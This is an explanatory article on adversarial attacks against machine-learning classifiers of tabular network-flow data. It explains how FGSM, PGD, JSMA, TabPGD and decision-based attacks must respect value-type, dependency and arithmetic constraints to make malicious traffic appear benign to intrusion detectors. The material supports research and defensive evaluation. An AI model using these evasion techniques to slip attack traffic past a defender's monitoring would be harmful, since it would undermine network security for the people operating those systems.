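# Feature constraints in adversarial attacks: fixed values, correlated features and features the attacker cannot control

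## Adversarial examples in records with mixed features

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. Most research has used images, where an attacker can alter any pixel and still have an image. Security software often works instead with a row of numbers and categories describing one network connection, such as its protocol, its packet count and the time the other machine took to answer. Some of these entries can hold only certain values, some depend on others, and some are outside the attacker's control. These limits, called feature constraints, reduce the changes an attacker can make, and researchers disagree about how much they protect the model.

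A classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers, called a feature vector, and returns a class. Each number in the list is a feature. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, for example, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) turned a 28-by-28 picture of a handwritten digit into 784 features, one for each pixel, with values from 0 to 1. Their neural network returned a probability for each of the ten digits, and the most probable digit became the label.

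The attacker starts from an input x that the classifier labels correctly and adds a perturbation, a list of changes to the features, so that the classifier mislabels the result. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack requires a particular one. Attacks in network security are usually targeted, because malicious traffic has to be labeled benign.

### Norms and budgets

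The problem would be trivial if the attacker could change everything, so researchers cap the size of the perturbation, which they measure with a norm. This cap is called the budget. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the three norms in common use. For example, if an attack changes the features (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) to (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the differences to be measured are 0.3, 0 and −0.4.

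- The l0 norm counts the features that changed. Here it is 2.
- The l2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of 0.3² + 0² + 0.4². Here it is 0.5.
- The l-infinity norm is the largest single change, whatever its direction. Here it is 0.4.

An l-infinity budget lets the attacker change every feature a little, while an l0 budget lets the attacker change only a few features, but by any amount.

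The l2 and l-infinity norms only make sense if the features share a scale. Raising a byte count from 1,000 to 1,001 and switching a yes/no feature from 0 to 1 are both changes of 1, but the first is negligible and the second turns a no into a yes. *Foolbox* (2017), a software toolbox for running attacks, deals with this by dividing each value by the width of its allowed range. If the byte count can run from 0 to 10,000, one extra byte counts as 0.0001 and the switch still counts as 1.

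### How three attacks choose a perturbation

The three attacks below use derivatives of the classifier, so the attacker needs its internal parameters. An attacker without them can often train a substitute model and use it to create adversarial examples that also fool the original.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step. It relies on the loss L, a number that grows as the classifier's output moves away from the correct label y. The gradient of the loss lists, for each feature, how fast the loss rises when that feature rises. FGSM keeps only the signs of that list and multiplies them by the l-infinity budget ε:

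$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y))$$

If the features are again (0.2, 0.5, 0.9), with a gradient of (3, −0.1, 0.8) and a budget of 0.2, the attack changes them to (0.4, 0.3, 1.1). The second feature moves as far as the first, even though the loss hardly depends on it. According to Goodfellow and colleagues, small steps like these do so much damage because neural networks behave almost linearly, so the effects of many small changes add up to a large change in the output.

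Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the FGSM step several times with a smaller step size. After each step, it projects the result back into the budget. For l-infinity, this means that any feature that has moved more than ε from its original value is reset to the nearest allowed value. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better, which makes PGD a natural test of a defence.

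The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), by Papernot and colleagues, uses an l0 budget, which limits the number of features changed, and makes large changes to a few features. It computes how each class's output responds to each feature and uses these responses to score the features. In the version that raises feature values, a feature scores zero if raising it would lower the target class's output or raise the combined output of the other classes. Otherwise, its score is the rate at which the target output rises multiplied by the rate at which the combined output of the others falls. The attack changes the top-scoring feature by a set amount, recomputes the scores, and repeats until the classifier returns the target class or the budget runs out. On handwritten digits, Papernot and colleagues changed pixels in pairs because few single pixels met both conditions for a nonzero score.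 They reached the target class 97.1% of the time and changed about 4% of the pixels on average, or roughly 32 out of 784.

### Why images suit these attacks

The FGSM example produced a value of 1.1 for a feature whose maximum is 1. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review of the field, describes how attacks on images fix this. The attack clips each pixel to the permitted range, which is 0 to 255 in an 8-bit image. On a scale that ends at 1, 1.1 becomes 1. Nothing else needs checking, because all pixels have the same range and the value of one pixel never rules out a value for another. The result may look odd, but it is still an image that a camera could in principle have recorded and any screen can display.

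An 8-bit pixel can take only 256 values, but rounding to the nearest one changes it by at most 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is small compared with most perturbation budgets. Neighbouring pixels in photographs also tend to be similar, but an attacker can break this pattern and still have an image.

Mądry and colleagues describe the attacker's options as a set S of allowed perturbations. For an image with an l-infinity budget, S is a box, and projecting onto it is easy because the attack can correct each feature independently. In principle, S could be any set, including all changes that result in a possible network record. But that set has gaps that small steps cannot cross, and the right correction for one feature may depend on how the attack has just changed another.

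The norms also lose part of their justification outside images. In an image, a small l2 or l-infinity distance is meant to indicate that a person would not notice the change. Carlini and Wagner concede that no norm captures human perception perfectly, but for images a norm can at least approximate it. People do not normally inspect network records by eye, so it is not useful to call a change of 0.1 in each feature "invisible".

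### Flow records and intrusion detection

A network intrusion detection system monitors the packets of data that computers send over a network, looking for signs of an attack. *Adversarial Challenges in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Ennaji, De Gaspari and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes systems that match traffic against the signatures of known attacks from systems that model normal traffic and flag departures from it. Machine learning could reduce the expert work needed to write the rules and constantly update them.

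*Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues, 2020) assumes that a program condenses the packets of a connection into a flow record, a single row of features, which a classifier then labels as benign or malicious. The attacker wants to adjust malicious traffic so that its row is labelled benign. However, FGSM, PGD and JSMA edit the row itself, and the row they return need not correspond to any traffic. The 2022 version of the study, *Adversarial Examples for Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Sheatsley, Papernot and colleagues), gives examples of what an attack built for images can produce, such as a flow with a negative round-trip time (the interval between sending a packet and receiving the reply), or one that uses the User Datagram Protocol (UDP) but carries flags that exist only in the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP). TCP and UDP are transport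 protocols, alternative sets of rules for carrying data between machines, and TCP flags are markers that open, manage and close a connection.

*Adversarial Machine Learning In Network Intrusion Detection Domain* (Alatwi and Morisset, 2021) reports that Abusnaina and colleagues judged generic attacks unsuitable because flow features, unlike image features, depend heavily on each other.

Two public datasets recur in this research. IEEE's *NSL-KDD*, a reference entry on the older one, traces it to 2009, when Tavallaee and three colleagues at the University of New Brunswick cleaned and rebalanced the KDD Cup 1999 data. The underlying traffic is therefore from the 1990s. Each record describes one connection by 41 features and a label, which is either normal or one of four attack families:

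- denial of service, which overloads a machine;
- probing, which looks for weaknesses;
- remote to local, in which an outsider gains access;
- user to root, in which an ordinary user gains administrator rights.

Some of NSL-KDD's 41 features describe the connection itself, some its content (such as failed logins), some the traffic within a two-second window, and some the host. The dataset has 125,973 training records and 22,543 test records. Its age is a weakness, and the University of New Brunswick concedes that it "may not be a perfect representative of existing real networks", but defends it as a way to compare detection methods. The university no longer offers the download, but Fraunhofer FKIE, a German research institute, points to an unofficial copy.

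UNSW-NB15 is a 2015 dataset with newer traffic and more modern attacks than NSL-KDD. Its creators generated both the normal and the malicious traffic with a commercial testing tool, IXIA PerfectStorm, so the attacks did not come from intruders on a working network. According to the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *CIC UNSW-NB15 Augmented Dataset*, they captured 100 gigabytes in two days, covering nine categories of attack, and extracted 47 features. Sheatsley and colleagues give 48 features, and the dataset's creators, Moustafa and Slay (2019), give 49 with the class label in *The UNSW-NB15 dataset*. The counts probably differ because they include different label columns.

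### Three characteristics, two kinds of limit

Sheatsley and colleagues define the constraints of network intrusion detection by three characteristics:

1. The values within a feature may be "fixed". Their example is binary as opposed to continuous features.
2. The values of different features may be correlated. TCP flags, for instance, go with TCP as the transport protocol.
3. The adversary may be unable to control some features, such as round-trip times.

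"Fixed" here means restricted to set values, not unchangeable. An attacker may well be able to switch a binary feature from 0 to 1, but cannot set it to 0.4. The paper's notation supports this reading, since it gives each feature a set of permissible values, {0, 1} for a binary feature and everything from 0 to 1 for a continuous one. "Value-type constraint" is a safer name. "Correlated" can also mislead, and "dependency" fits better, because the example describes a rule rather than a statistical tendency like that between neighbouring pixels.

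The three characteristics also include two kinds of limit. Domain constraints restrict which records can exist, whoever produces them. Attacker limits restrict what a particular attacker can change, or can change without spoiling the attack. Value-type constraints and dependencies are domain constraints, because no one can send 10.4 packets or a UDP packet with a TCP flag. Uncontrollable features are attacker limits. For example, an attacker on a machine in the same building as the target might have a connection with a round-trip time of 5 milliseconds, but an attacker whose traffic crosses an ocean cannot.

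Sheatsley and colleagues distinguish constrained domains from constrained adversaries, who can alter only a limited number of features or only certain ones, and they set out to study both together. By that description, their third characteristic belongs with the adversary, and when they test it they call it a second type of constraint. The same feature can be subject to both a domain constraint and an attacker limit. For example, the domain rules out a negative round-trip time, and the attacker may also be unable to bring about some positive values.

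A record that breaks a domain constraint is called "illegal". No attacker could produce such a record, so a classifier's mistake on it is not by itself a security failure. A mistake on a legal record that one attacker cannot produce could still matter, because another attacker may be able to produce it.

The budget is a separate restriction, because the researcher chooses it. Sheatsley and colleagues favour l0 for network data, partly because an attacker may control only some features. l0 seems to fit such data better than a norm meant to imitate eyesight, but the fit is loose. An l0 budget of 5 limits the number of features that may change without restricting which ones, so all five could be features that the attacker cannot control.

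### An invented flow record

An invented record describes a connection that uses TCP and the File Transfer Protocol (FTP), which transfers files over TCP. The SYN indicator is 1 if the connection included a SYN flag, which opens a TCP connection, and 0 if it did not. The connection had 10 packets with a mean size of 100 bytes, for a total of 1,000 bytes, and its round-trip time was 20 milliseconds. An attack that treats every entry as freely changeable, like a pixel, might return the values on the right.

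| Feature | Original record | After an unconstrained attack |
|---|---|---|
| Transport protocol | TCP | UDP |
| Service | FTP | FTP |
| SYN indicator | 1 | 0.7 |
| Packets | 10 | 10.4 |
| Mean packet size (bytes) | 100 | 93 |
| Total bytes | 1,000 | 1,060 |
| Round-trip time (ms) | 20 | 14 |

Six of the seven entries have changed. Each new value is within its feature's ordinary range, so clipping would not change any of them.

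## Features that take only certain values

In the altered record, the SYN indicator of 0.7 and the packet count of 10.4 are impossible whatever the other entries contain. The protocol value, UDP, is permitted on its own but conflicts with other entries in the record.

What an attacker can do to a single feature depends on its type.

- A binary feature has two values, so the only possible change is a flip.
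- A categorical feature takes one value from a list with no order. The attacker can replace TCP with UDP or with ICMP (the Internet Control Message Protocol, which carries error and diagnostic messages), but cannot move a little way from one to another.
- A whole-number feature moves in steps of 1. If a packet count can run from 0 to 10,000, one packet is 0.0001 of the range, and an l-infinity budget of 0.1 allows a change of 1,000 packets in either direction. If a count of failed logins runs from 0 to 5, one login is 0.2 of the range and the same budget allows no change at all.
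- A continuous feature, such as a duration, can take any value in its range. Here the attacks designed for images work as they are, with clipping.

### One-hot encoding

A neural network multiplies its inputs by weights, so categories have to become numbers. Writing TCP as 1, UDP as 2 and ICMP as 3 would place UDP halfway between the other two, although that position has no meaning. One-hot encoding instead gives each category its own indicator and sets exactly one of them to 1, so TCP becomes (1, 0, 0), UDP becomes (0, 1, 0) and ICMP becomes (0, 0, 1).

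This makes the input much longer. In the experiments of Sheatsley and colleagues, the 41 features of NSL-KDD became 123 inputs. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of attacks on tabular data, used the Adult dataset, which describes people by their income and circumstances. Its eight categorical features became 99 indicators, next to only six numerical features, so most of the entries that an attack on such a model could change are indicators.

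The values of three protocol indicators are legal only if each indicator is 0 or 1 and they sum to 1. The first condition alone allows eight combinations, but only three are legal. Of the other five, (0, 0, 0) has no protocol, three have two protocols at once, and (1, 1, 1) has all three. The second condition alone excludes these five but allows fractional values such as (0.5, 0.5, 0). With ten categories, only 10 of the 1,024 combinations of 0s and 1s are legal.

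Some datasets leave out the indicator for one category and represent that category with a row of zeros. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) still treat a row of zeros as invalid, because an attack cannot distinguish an omitted category from a missing one.

### A gain that rounding cancels

Suppose a linear model labels a flow malicious when its score is above 0. The TCP indicator has a weight of 3, and the UDP and ICMP indicators each have a weight of 0. A malicious TCP flow has a score of 0.2, and the attacker runs FGSM on only these three indicators with an l-infinity budget of 0.1.

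FGSM moves the TCP indicator from 1 to 0.9. This lowers the score by 3 × 0.1 = 0.3, to −0.1, and the model returns "benign". However, no real flow can have the values (0.9, 0, 0). Rounding to the nearest legal value restores (1, 0, 0) and the original score of 0.2, which undoes the attack. Switching the flow to UDP would have lowered the score by 3, to −2.8, so the model is vulnerable to a legal change in this feature, but FGSM produced an impossible one instead.

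A larger budget causes other problems. Suppose the UDP and ICMP weights are slightly negative, so that raising either indicator also lowers the score, and the budget is 0.6. FGSM returns (0.4, 0.6, 0.6). Rounding each indicator separately gives (0, 1, 1), which is two protocols at once. Setting the largest indicator to 1 and the others to 0 would give a legal value, but UDP and ICMP are tied because FGSM moves every feature by the same amount. Choosing either one changes the TCP indicator by 1, which exceeds the budget.

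*Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning* (2026) gives a general bound on what rounding can cost. The paper concerns attacks that corrupt training data, but the attacker there has a similar problem, because the solution has to consist of whole numbers. If F is the quantity that the attacker wants to make small, w is the fractional solution and ŵ is its rounded version, then

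$$F(\hat{w}) - F(w) \le \nabla F(w)^\top (\hat{w} - w) + \frac{\xi}{2}\,\|\hat{w} - w\|_2^2$$

where ξ limits how quickly the gradient can change. In the TCP example, F is the score, the gradient is 3 and rounding moves the indicator by 0.1. The model is linear, so ξ is 0 and the bound is 0.3, which is exactly the gain that disappeared. If the packet count also had a weight of 3, rounding 10.4 packets to 10 would move the scaled feature by 0.00004 and change the score by 0.00012. So rounding is a reasonable repair for counts with a wide range and a poor one for indicators.

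### The distance to another category

Switching from TCP to UDP changes the indicators by (−1, 1, 0). The largest single change is 1, the straight-line distance is √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41, and the number of changed entries is 2. The same calculation gives the size of other legal changes.

| Legal change | l-infinity | l2 | l0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One packet, on a range of 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 1 |
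| Flip of a binary feature stored as one entry | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Switch of one category | 1 | √2 | 2 |
| Switch of two categories | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Switch of m categories | 1 | √(2m) | 2m |

The records within a given budget form a "ball" around the original. An l-infinity ball with a radius below 1 contains no valid switch of category. At a radius of 1 it contains every combination of switches, because the l-infinity distance does not grow with the number of switches. No l-infinity budget can therefore allow two switches but rule out three. An l0 budget of 4 can, although it also lets the attacker change four numerical features by any amount.

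He and colleagues tested seven nonzero budgets from 0.01 to 1. At the six budgets below 1, a legal record from the Adult data can differ from the original only in its six numerical features. Yet the study's success rate counts every misclassified output, legal or not. The study also measures how noticeable a perturbation is in four ways, but none of them checks that each categorical feature has exactly one active indicator. He and colleagues found that FGSM and PGD succeeded more often on Adult than two attacks based on l2, but that ranking may not hold for legal records.

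l0 figures need some care too. Sheatsley and colleagues report an average perturbation of about 4.18 features in one NSL-KDD run, or 3.39%, which is a share of the 123 encoded inputs. Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025), in *CaFA*, a system for attacking classifiers of tabular data, group a category's indicators into a single feature. The same switch could count as 2 in one study and 1 in the other.

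### Rounding, single steps and whole switches

The simplest way to get valid values is to run an ordinary attack and round at the end. This works with any existing attack, but the search optimises the unrounded record, which the attacker will never use. The practice is still common. *DASH* (2026) compares its method for finding small changes that would alter a model's decision with several older methods. Two of the older methods, including a variant of PGD, restore valid categories only before the final evaluation, and two others do not restore them consistently during the search.

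Another option is to change features in steps of plus or minus 1 from the start, using the gradient to choose which feature to change. *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning* proposes this as a faster alternative to rounding. Every intermediate solution is a whole number, so no rounding is needed that could cancel the attack's gains. However, choosing one step at a time misses pairs of changes that help only in combination, and steps of one packet are slow if the attacker needs to add 1,000. Single steps also fail for one-hot indicators. Raising UDP from 0 to 1 gives (1, 1, 0), which is invalid until TCP falls to 0.

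An attack can avoid this by treating the two changes as one move and trying each category in turn. The slope for the new category's indicator minus the slope for the old one gives a quick estimate of each switch's effect. In the TCP example this is 0 − 3 = −3, which is exact because the model is linear. In a neural network, the estimate can be badly wrong because it assumes that slopes measured at one point hold over a distance of 1.

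*MUGEN* (2026), a method for altering graph data so that models cannot learn from it, uses the gradient only to rank the possible switches, then computes the true effect of the highest-ranked few. It avoids fractional categories because a step that improves the fractional problem may not improve the real one. The modified JSMA of Sheatsley and colleagues also replaces one category with another, then corrects any entries that the new category rules out and counts those corrections in the l0 distance.

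This approach takes extra computation and can still miss combinations. A record with three possible protocols, ten services and five connection states has 15 single switches to test but 150 combinations. Mixed-integer programming, which includes the rules in the optimisation problem, can search all the combinations, but it can become very slow with large models.

### TabPGD, a gradient attack for mixed features

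The attack inside CaFA, called TabPGD, treats each type of feature differently. It is in current use: Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, chose CaFA for their tests on tabular data because it ensures valid inputs. TabPGD starts from a random point near the original record and repeats these steps up to 100 times:

1. It computes the gradient of the loss, as PGD does.
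2. It moves each continuous feature by a fixed fraction of that feature's range.
3. It moves whole-number features in the same way and rounds them.
4. For each category, it adds the new gradient of every indicator to a running total. It sets the indicator with the largest total to 1 and the others to 0.
5. It clips the ordered features (the continuous and whole-number ones) to their ranges and to the budget, and stops if the model now gives a wrong label.

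Unlike rounding, this method keeps running totals. If the gradient points slightly towards UDP at every step, rounding undoes the small change each time, whereas the running total adds the changes up until UDP overtakes the other categories.

Ben-Tov and colleagues also avoid the problem with l-infinity balls by applying their budget, 1/30 of a feature's range, only to ordered features. To limit how many features change, including categorical ones, they run the attack repeatedly and freeze the least important feature each time. This removed up to half of the changes, and the successful attacks that also obeyed the study's other rules changed 15–30% of the features on average.

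A whole-number feature with a range below 30 still cannot change under this budget, because one unit is more than 1/30 of its range. The step size is only 1/3,000 of the range. If the attack rounds to the nearest whole number after every step, as the paper describes, any whole-number feature with a range below 1,500 would never leave its starting value, unless the software keeps the fractions between steps.

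Still, respecting value types seems to help in practice. Ben-Tov and colleagues tried to rebuild 11 real phishing pages by hand to match the altered records. Enforcing the value types was enough to make some attacks feasible, for instance because the web address now had a whole number of characters.

### Attacks that see only the label

TabPGD needs gradients, which models built from decision trees do not provide. Decision-based attacks need only the label the model returns. Boundary Attack starts from an input the model already gets wrong and moves it towards the original, keeping only the moves that preserve the wrong label. HopSkipJump also follows the model's decision boundary, but it uses the returned labels to estimate the best direction, so it needs fewer queries. Both attacks pass through points between two inputs. Such points exist for images, but a categorical feature such as network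 protocol has no value between TCP and UDP.

Alatwi and Morisset describe an early adaptation of these attacks to network data, in which Peng and colleagues changed both continuous and discrete traffic features. The attack cut a neural network's confidence in the correct class from 90% to 49%.

*Boundary on the Table* (Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues, 2025) presents a more recent version, which adds random noise to continuous features and replaces categories with other permitted categories. The attack chooses what to change using SHAP values, which estimate how much each feature contributed to a prediction. It also uses them to order the categories, so that the search can treat some as closer than others, and it snaps each result to a permitted value. Kazoom and colleagues report targeted success rates above 95% within ten iterations for all 40 combinations of eight models and five datasets.

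These figures probably overstate the danger. The attack succeeded 100% of the time on two datasets, one of tic-tac-toe boards and one of weights on a balance. In both, the features determine the correct answer, so changing them can change that answer (moving a weight can tip the scale, for example), and the model's new label may be correct. Kazoom and colleagues also say that the attacker needs only labels, but SHAP values normally require a model's scores or many additional queries, and the paper reports iterations instead of queries. None of the five datasets contains network traffic.

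Silva and colleagues attacked a network traffic classifier built from decision trees. It used four features: the number of bytes sent, the longest gap between packets, the protocol and the connection's state. "State" is a categorical feature with one indicator for each state, such as a connection that ended in a reset. They ran each attack on 1,000 records, once in its original form and once with a repair at the end that rounded whole-number features and kept only the largest indicator for each categorical feature.

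The original HopSkipJump pushed State indicators as high as 247,739. Each indicator was active in roughly 800 of the 1,000 records, so the average flow was in more than eight states at once instead of one. The values are probably this large because of the byte count, if the attack searched all columns on one scale. Such values can still fool the classifier because a decision tree only checks whether a value is above a threshold, and 247,739 passes the same test as 1.

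In the repaired version, every State indicator was 0 or 1 and each record had one state. The attacks also became much less effective.

| Attack | Goal | Original success (%) | Success after repair (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | Any wrong label | 81.8 | 42.9 |
| HopSkipJump | One chosen label | 100 | 48.3 |
| Boundary Attack | Any wrong label | 68.8 | 9.4 |
| Boundary Attack | One chosen label | 100 | 12.21 |

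The records were repaired to have legal values only after the search had finished, so the attacks could not search for another legal record when the repair made one fail. If a record fools the model by being in eight states at once, for example, keeping only one state removes the combination that worked. The result therefore doesn't show that requiring legal values protects this classifier.

Silva and colleagues also ran A2PM, an attack that is given the list of categorical and whole-number features from the start. It caused a wrong label for 89.2% of the records and produced the chosen label for 84.53%, while changing about one category in a typical record. It took less than a second, whereas HopSkipJump took about three minutes. The test used one classifier and only four features, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other systems, but most of the drop in the table seems to come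 from the late repair.

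## Features that depend on one another

Suppose an attack changes only the protocol in the invented flow record, from TCP to UDP. The record is now illegal, because the SYN indicator is still 1 and the service is still FTP, and both require TCP.

Checking one feature at a time cannot catch this invalid combination, because every value is allowed on its own. The record also passes the tests that Silva and colleagues use for categorical features, since it has exactly one protocol and one service. To reject it, a checker needs rules about which values can occur together.

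### Rules and tendencies

A statistical correlation is only a tendency, so an attacker can break it. In the opening records of a copy of NSL-KDD on Hugging Face, each completed web connection sent between 199 and 353 bytes to the server. An attacker could send 3,000 bytes, which would be unusual, but nothing about the network prevents it. A dependency, by contrast, has no exceptions. For example, a UDP packet has no field for a SYN flag, and ten packets of 110 bytes cannot add up to 1,000 bytes.

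A correlation coefficient does not distinguish a strict rule between features from a tendency with many exceptions. Either can produce a high coefficient, and a strict rule can also produce a low one. For example, total bytes always equal the packet count times the mean packet size, but the count may correlate only weakly with the total in a given dataset, because ten packets of 100 bytes have the same total as 100 packets of 10 bytes. Sheatsley and colleagues computed coefficients for all the features in NSL-KDD as a possible way to find the features that restrict others. The protocols correlated with most of the other features, as they had expected. The timing features scored even higher at first, but mainly because they correlated with each other.

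The same problem affects attacks that use generative models, which learn to produce records resembling the training data. According to *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a systematic review, these models are meant to preserve the joint distribution of the features but often have difficulty enforcing complex dependencies. For example, a generated record can closely resemble the training data but still have a total that is a few bytes off.

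### The flag column in NSL-KDD

The "flag" column in NSL-KDD gives one status for each connection. *Intrusion Detector Learning*, the documentation for the original KDD Cup data at the University of California, Irvine, defines it as the "normal or error status of the connection". The column has 11 possible values. For example, SF means that the connection opened and closed normally, S0 that an attempt to connect got no reply, and REJ that the other machine refused it. The column does not list the TCP flags that individual packets carried.

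UDP records also have a status. In the opening rows of the Hugging Face copy, every UDP and ICMP record has the value SF, while the TCP records have SF, S0, REJ or RSTR (a reset by the other machine). Zeek, a widely used network monitor, uses similar codes. In *FENCE*, a framework for attacks on constrained data, Chernikova and Oprea (2019) reproduce a Zeek log in which a UDP connection to port 53, used for domain-name lookups, also has the state SF.

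Sheatsley and colleagues illustrate dependencies with TCP flag features that are 1 for TCP flows and 0 for all others. A program that applied this rule to the flag column in NSL-KDD would erase the status of every UDP record and make legal records illegal. The rules they extracted from NSL-KDD avoid this mistake because they include SF among the permitted values for UDP and ICMP. A UDP record in NSL-KDD must have the status SF, whereas a separate SYN indicator, like the one in the invented record, must be 0 for UDP.

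### Primary and secondary features

Sheatsley and colleagues call a feature primary if setting it to a particular value limits the values other features can take, and secondary if it does not. In NSL-KDD they chose the protocol as the primary feature, because most other features describe something that depends on it, such as the service or the connection's status. Primary features can also restrict each other. For example, a connection that uses SSL, an encryption protocol, must use TCP, and TCP then restricts the rest of the record.

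They write a rule in this form:

$$\forall x \in \mathbb{X}: \; x_k \Rightarrow (x_1 \in Y_1) \land (x_2 \in Y_2) \land \cdots \land (x_n \in Y_n)$$

- ∀x ∈ 𝕏 means "for every record x in the dataset 𝕏".
- x_k is the condition that the primary feature k is active, for example that the TCP indicator is 1.
- ⇒ means "implies". If the flow uses TCP, everything on the right must hold. If it does not, this rule has no effect.
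- x_1 to x_n are the values of the record's features.
- Y_1 to Y_n are the sets of permitted values, one for each feature, and ∈ means "belongs to".
- ∧ means "and", so a single forbidden value is enough to break the rule.

The permitted sets depend on the primary feature, although the notation does not show this. The set for the SYN indicator is {0, 1} under TCP and {0} under UDP. The altered record breaks the UDP rule because its SYN indicator is 1.

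The rule also applies in reverse. If UDP and ICMP both exclude FTP, a record whose service is FTP must use TCP. Secondary features impose no limits of their own in this scheme, but an attacker who changes one may still have to change the protocol.

Each part of the right-hand side involves only one feature. Once the protocol is fixed, a program can check the other features separately, much as it would check pixels, except that each has its own set of permitted values. This makes the rules easy to apply, but they cannot express a relation such as "total bytes equals packets times mean size", because whether a total is permitted depends on two other numbers.

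### What each protocol leaves open

The rules for NSL-KDD leave 112 features open under TCP, 27 under UDP and 29 under ICMP. Sheatsley and colleagues divide them by type.

| Type of feature | Open under TCP | Open under UDP | Open under ICMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 81 | 12 | 14 |
| Content | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Timing-based | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| Host-based | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| All types | 112 | 27 | 29 |

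These figures count encoded inputs, so each service and each status counts separately. This makes the gap between TCP and the others look larger than it is. The 81 basic inputs under TCP come from at most nine original features, and most of those inputs represent services. An attacker with a TCP flow can choose from many services, but each connection can have only one.

NSL-KDD has 70 services and 11 statuses, which gives 770 possible pairs. UDP permits five services and one status, so only five of those pairs are legal for a UDP flow. Six are legal for an ICMP flow.

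An attacker also cannot change content features in UDP or ICMP flows. These features describe what happened inside a session, such as failed logins or file creation, and only TCP records in the dataset have nonzero values for them. In nearly all of its adversarial examples, the attack by Sheatsley and colleagues set the service to IRC, a chat protocol that uses TCP, and raised the number of operations on access control files, a content feature. They traced this to the data, where these values occur mostly in benign records. A UDP flow can have neither value, so the attack must first change it to a TCP flow.

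The differences in the timing-based row come from how UCI defines the error rates. One group covers recent connections to the same host, and another covers recent connections to the same service. A UDP flow can follow failed TCP connections to the same host, so its same-host error rates can be above 0. Connections to the same UDP service normally use UDP as well and cannot have TCP errors. The rules therefore allow same-host error rates above 0 under UDP, but not same-service ones. One UDP record in the Hugging Face copy has a rejection rate of 0.77 for earlier connections to its host, but 0 for those that also used its service.

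### Resolving a conflict

Sheatsley and colleagues' attack applies these rules during its search. After each change, a second algorithm checks for conflicts and corrects them. Their example starts with a UDP flow whose service is TFTP, a simple file-transfer protocol that runs over UDP.

1. The attack scores the possible changes and finds that switching the service to FTP would help most, so it makes the switch.
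2. The algorithm checks whether FTP is itself a primary feature. It is not, because the primary features are the three protocols.
3. It then checks whether exactly one protocol permits FTP. Only TCP does, so the algorithm switches the flow from UDP to TCP. It also limits the rest of the search to features that TCP permits.
4. It sets every feature that TCP does not permit to 0.

If the attack selects a protocol directly, the algorithm switches to it and limits the search in the same way. If the attack changes a feature to a value that two protocols permit, the algorithm keeps the current protocol if it is one of them and otherwise switches to the one with the higher score. If all three protocols permit the value, as with the number of recent connections, the protocol stays the same.

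Switching the service from TFTP to FTP was meant as one change, but it changes at least four features in the encoded record. The TFTP and UDP indicators go from 1 to 0, and the FTP and TCP indicators go from 0 to 1. Any other feature that the last step resets adds to the count. All of these changes count towards the l0 distance, so a limit of 3 would rule out this switch but allow one between two TCP services, which changes two features. In the NSL-KDD run, where the attack changed about 4.18 features on average, this switch alone would account for nearly that many.

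The list of available features also only gets shorter during the search. Once the algorithm has switched a flow to TCP, it cannot return to a service that exists only under UDP, even if that service would be a better choice at a later step.

The last step has a problem when the switch goes the other way. Suppose the attack changes a TCP flow with the service FTP and the status S0 directly to UDP. UDP permits neither value, so the algorithm sets both indicators to 0. But every UDP record needs a service and the status SF, and no step in the published algorithm chooses a UDP service or sets SF to 1. The resulting flow would obey the protocol rule but break the rule that each category needs exactly one active indicator. Setting an entry to 0 works for a separate yes/no feature such as the SYN indicator, but a category needs a replacement value. The attack might still add a service later in its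 search, and the software may handle the case differently from the published steps.

### Arithmetical dependencies

In the invented record, the total number of bytes equals the number of packets times their mean size. With p for packets, m for mean size and t for the total,

$$t = p \times m$$

In the original record, the total equals the number of packets times the mean size, since 10 × 100 = 1,000. If the attacker raises the mean size to 110 bytes and still sends 10 packets, the total has to be 1,100. The record from the unconstrained attack has 10.4 packets, a mean of 93 and a total of 1,060, but 10.4 × 93 is 967.2. Rounding the packets to 10 changes the product to 930, which is further from 1,060.

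Any two of these three features determine the third, provided that there is at least one packet, so no legal change affects only one of them. The attacker can keep the total at 1,000 bytes by sending 8 packets with a mean of 125 bytes, but this changes both the count and the mean. An l0 budget of 1 therefore allows no change to these features.

The equation can also make a continuous feature discrete. The total must be a whole number of bytes, so with 10 packets the mean can change only in steps of 0.1. A mean of 93.25, for example, would require a total of 932.5 bytes.

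### Lost degrees of freedom

Without the equation, a record with three continuous features can move in three independent directions. The equation leaves only two, because the attacker can choose p and m freely, but those values determine t. On a graph with three axes, the legal records form a curved surface. In general, d continuous features linked by k independent equations leave d − k free directions.

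An equation is independent only if it does not follow from the others. Suppose the record also contained the duration of the connection and the average number of bytes per second. The five features would then be linked by two independent equations, since the total is packets times mean size and the rate is the total divided by the duration. This leaves three free directions. The rate times the duration also equals packets times mean size, but this follows from the first two equations, so it does not remove another free direction.

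A random perturbation almost never lands on such a surface. For any perturbed values of p and m, only one value of t is correct, and a continuous random number has probability zero of equaling one exact value. This is true however small the perturbation is.

In practice, computers round numbers and checkers accept small errors, so the probability is tiny rather than zero. Suppose an attack picks the total at random between 900 and 1,100 bytes, the correct total is in that range, and the checker accepts anything within half a byte of it. About one attempt in 200 will pass. With three such equations and three separate random totals, the chance of passing all three is about one in 8 million. FGSM does not choose its steps at random, but it has the same difficulty because it changes every feature by the same share of its range without taking the equation into account.

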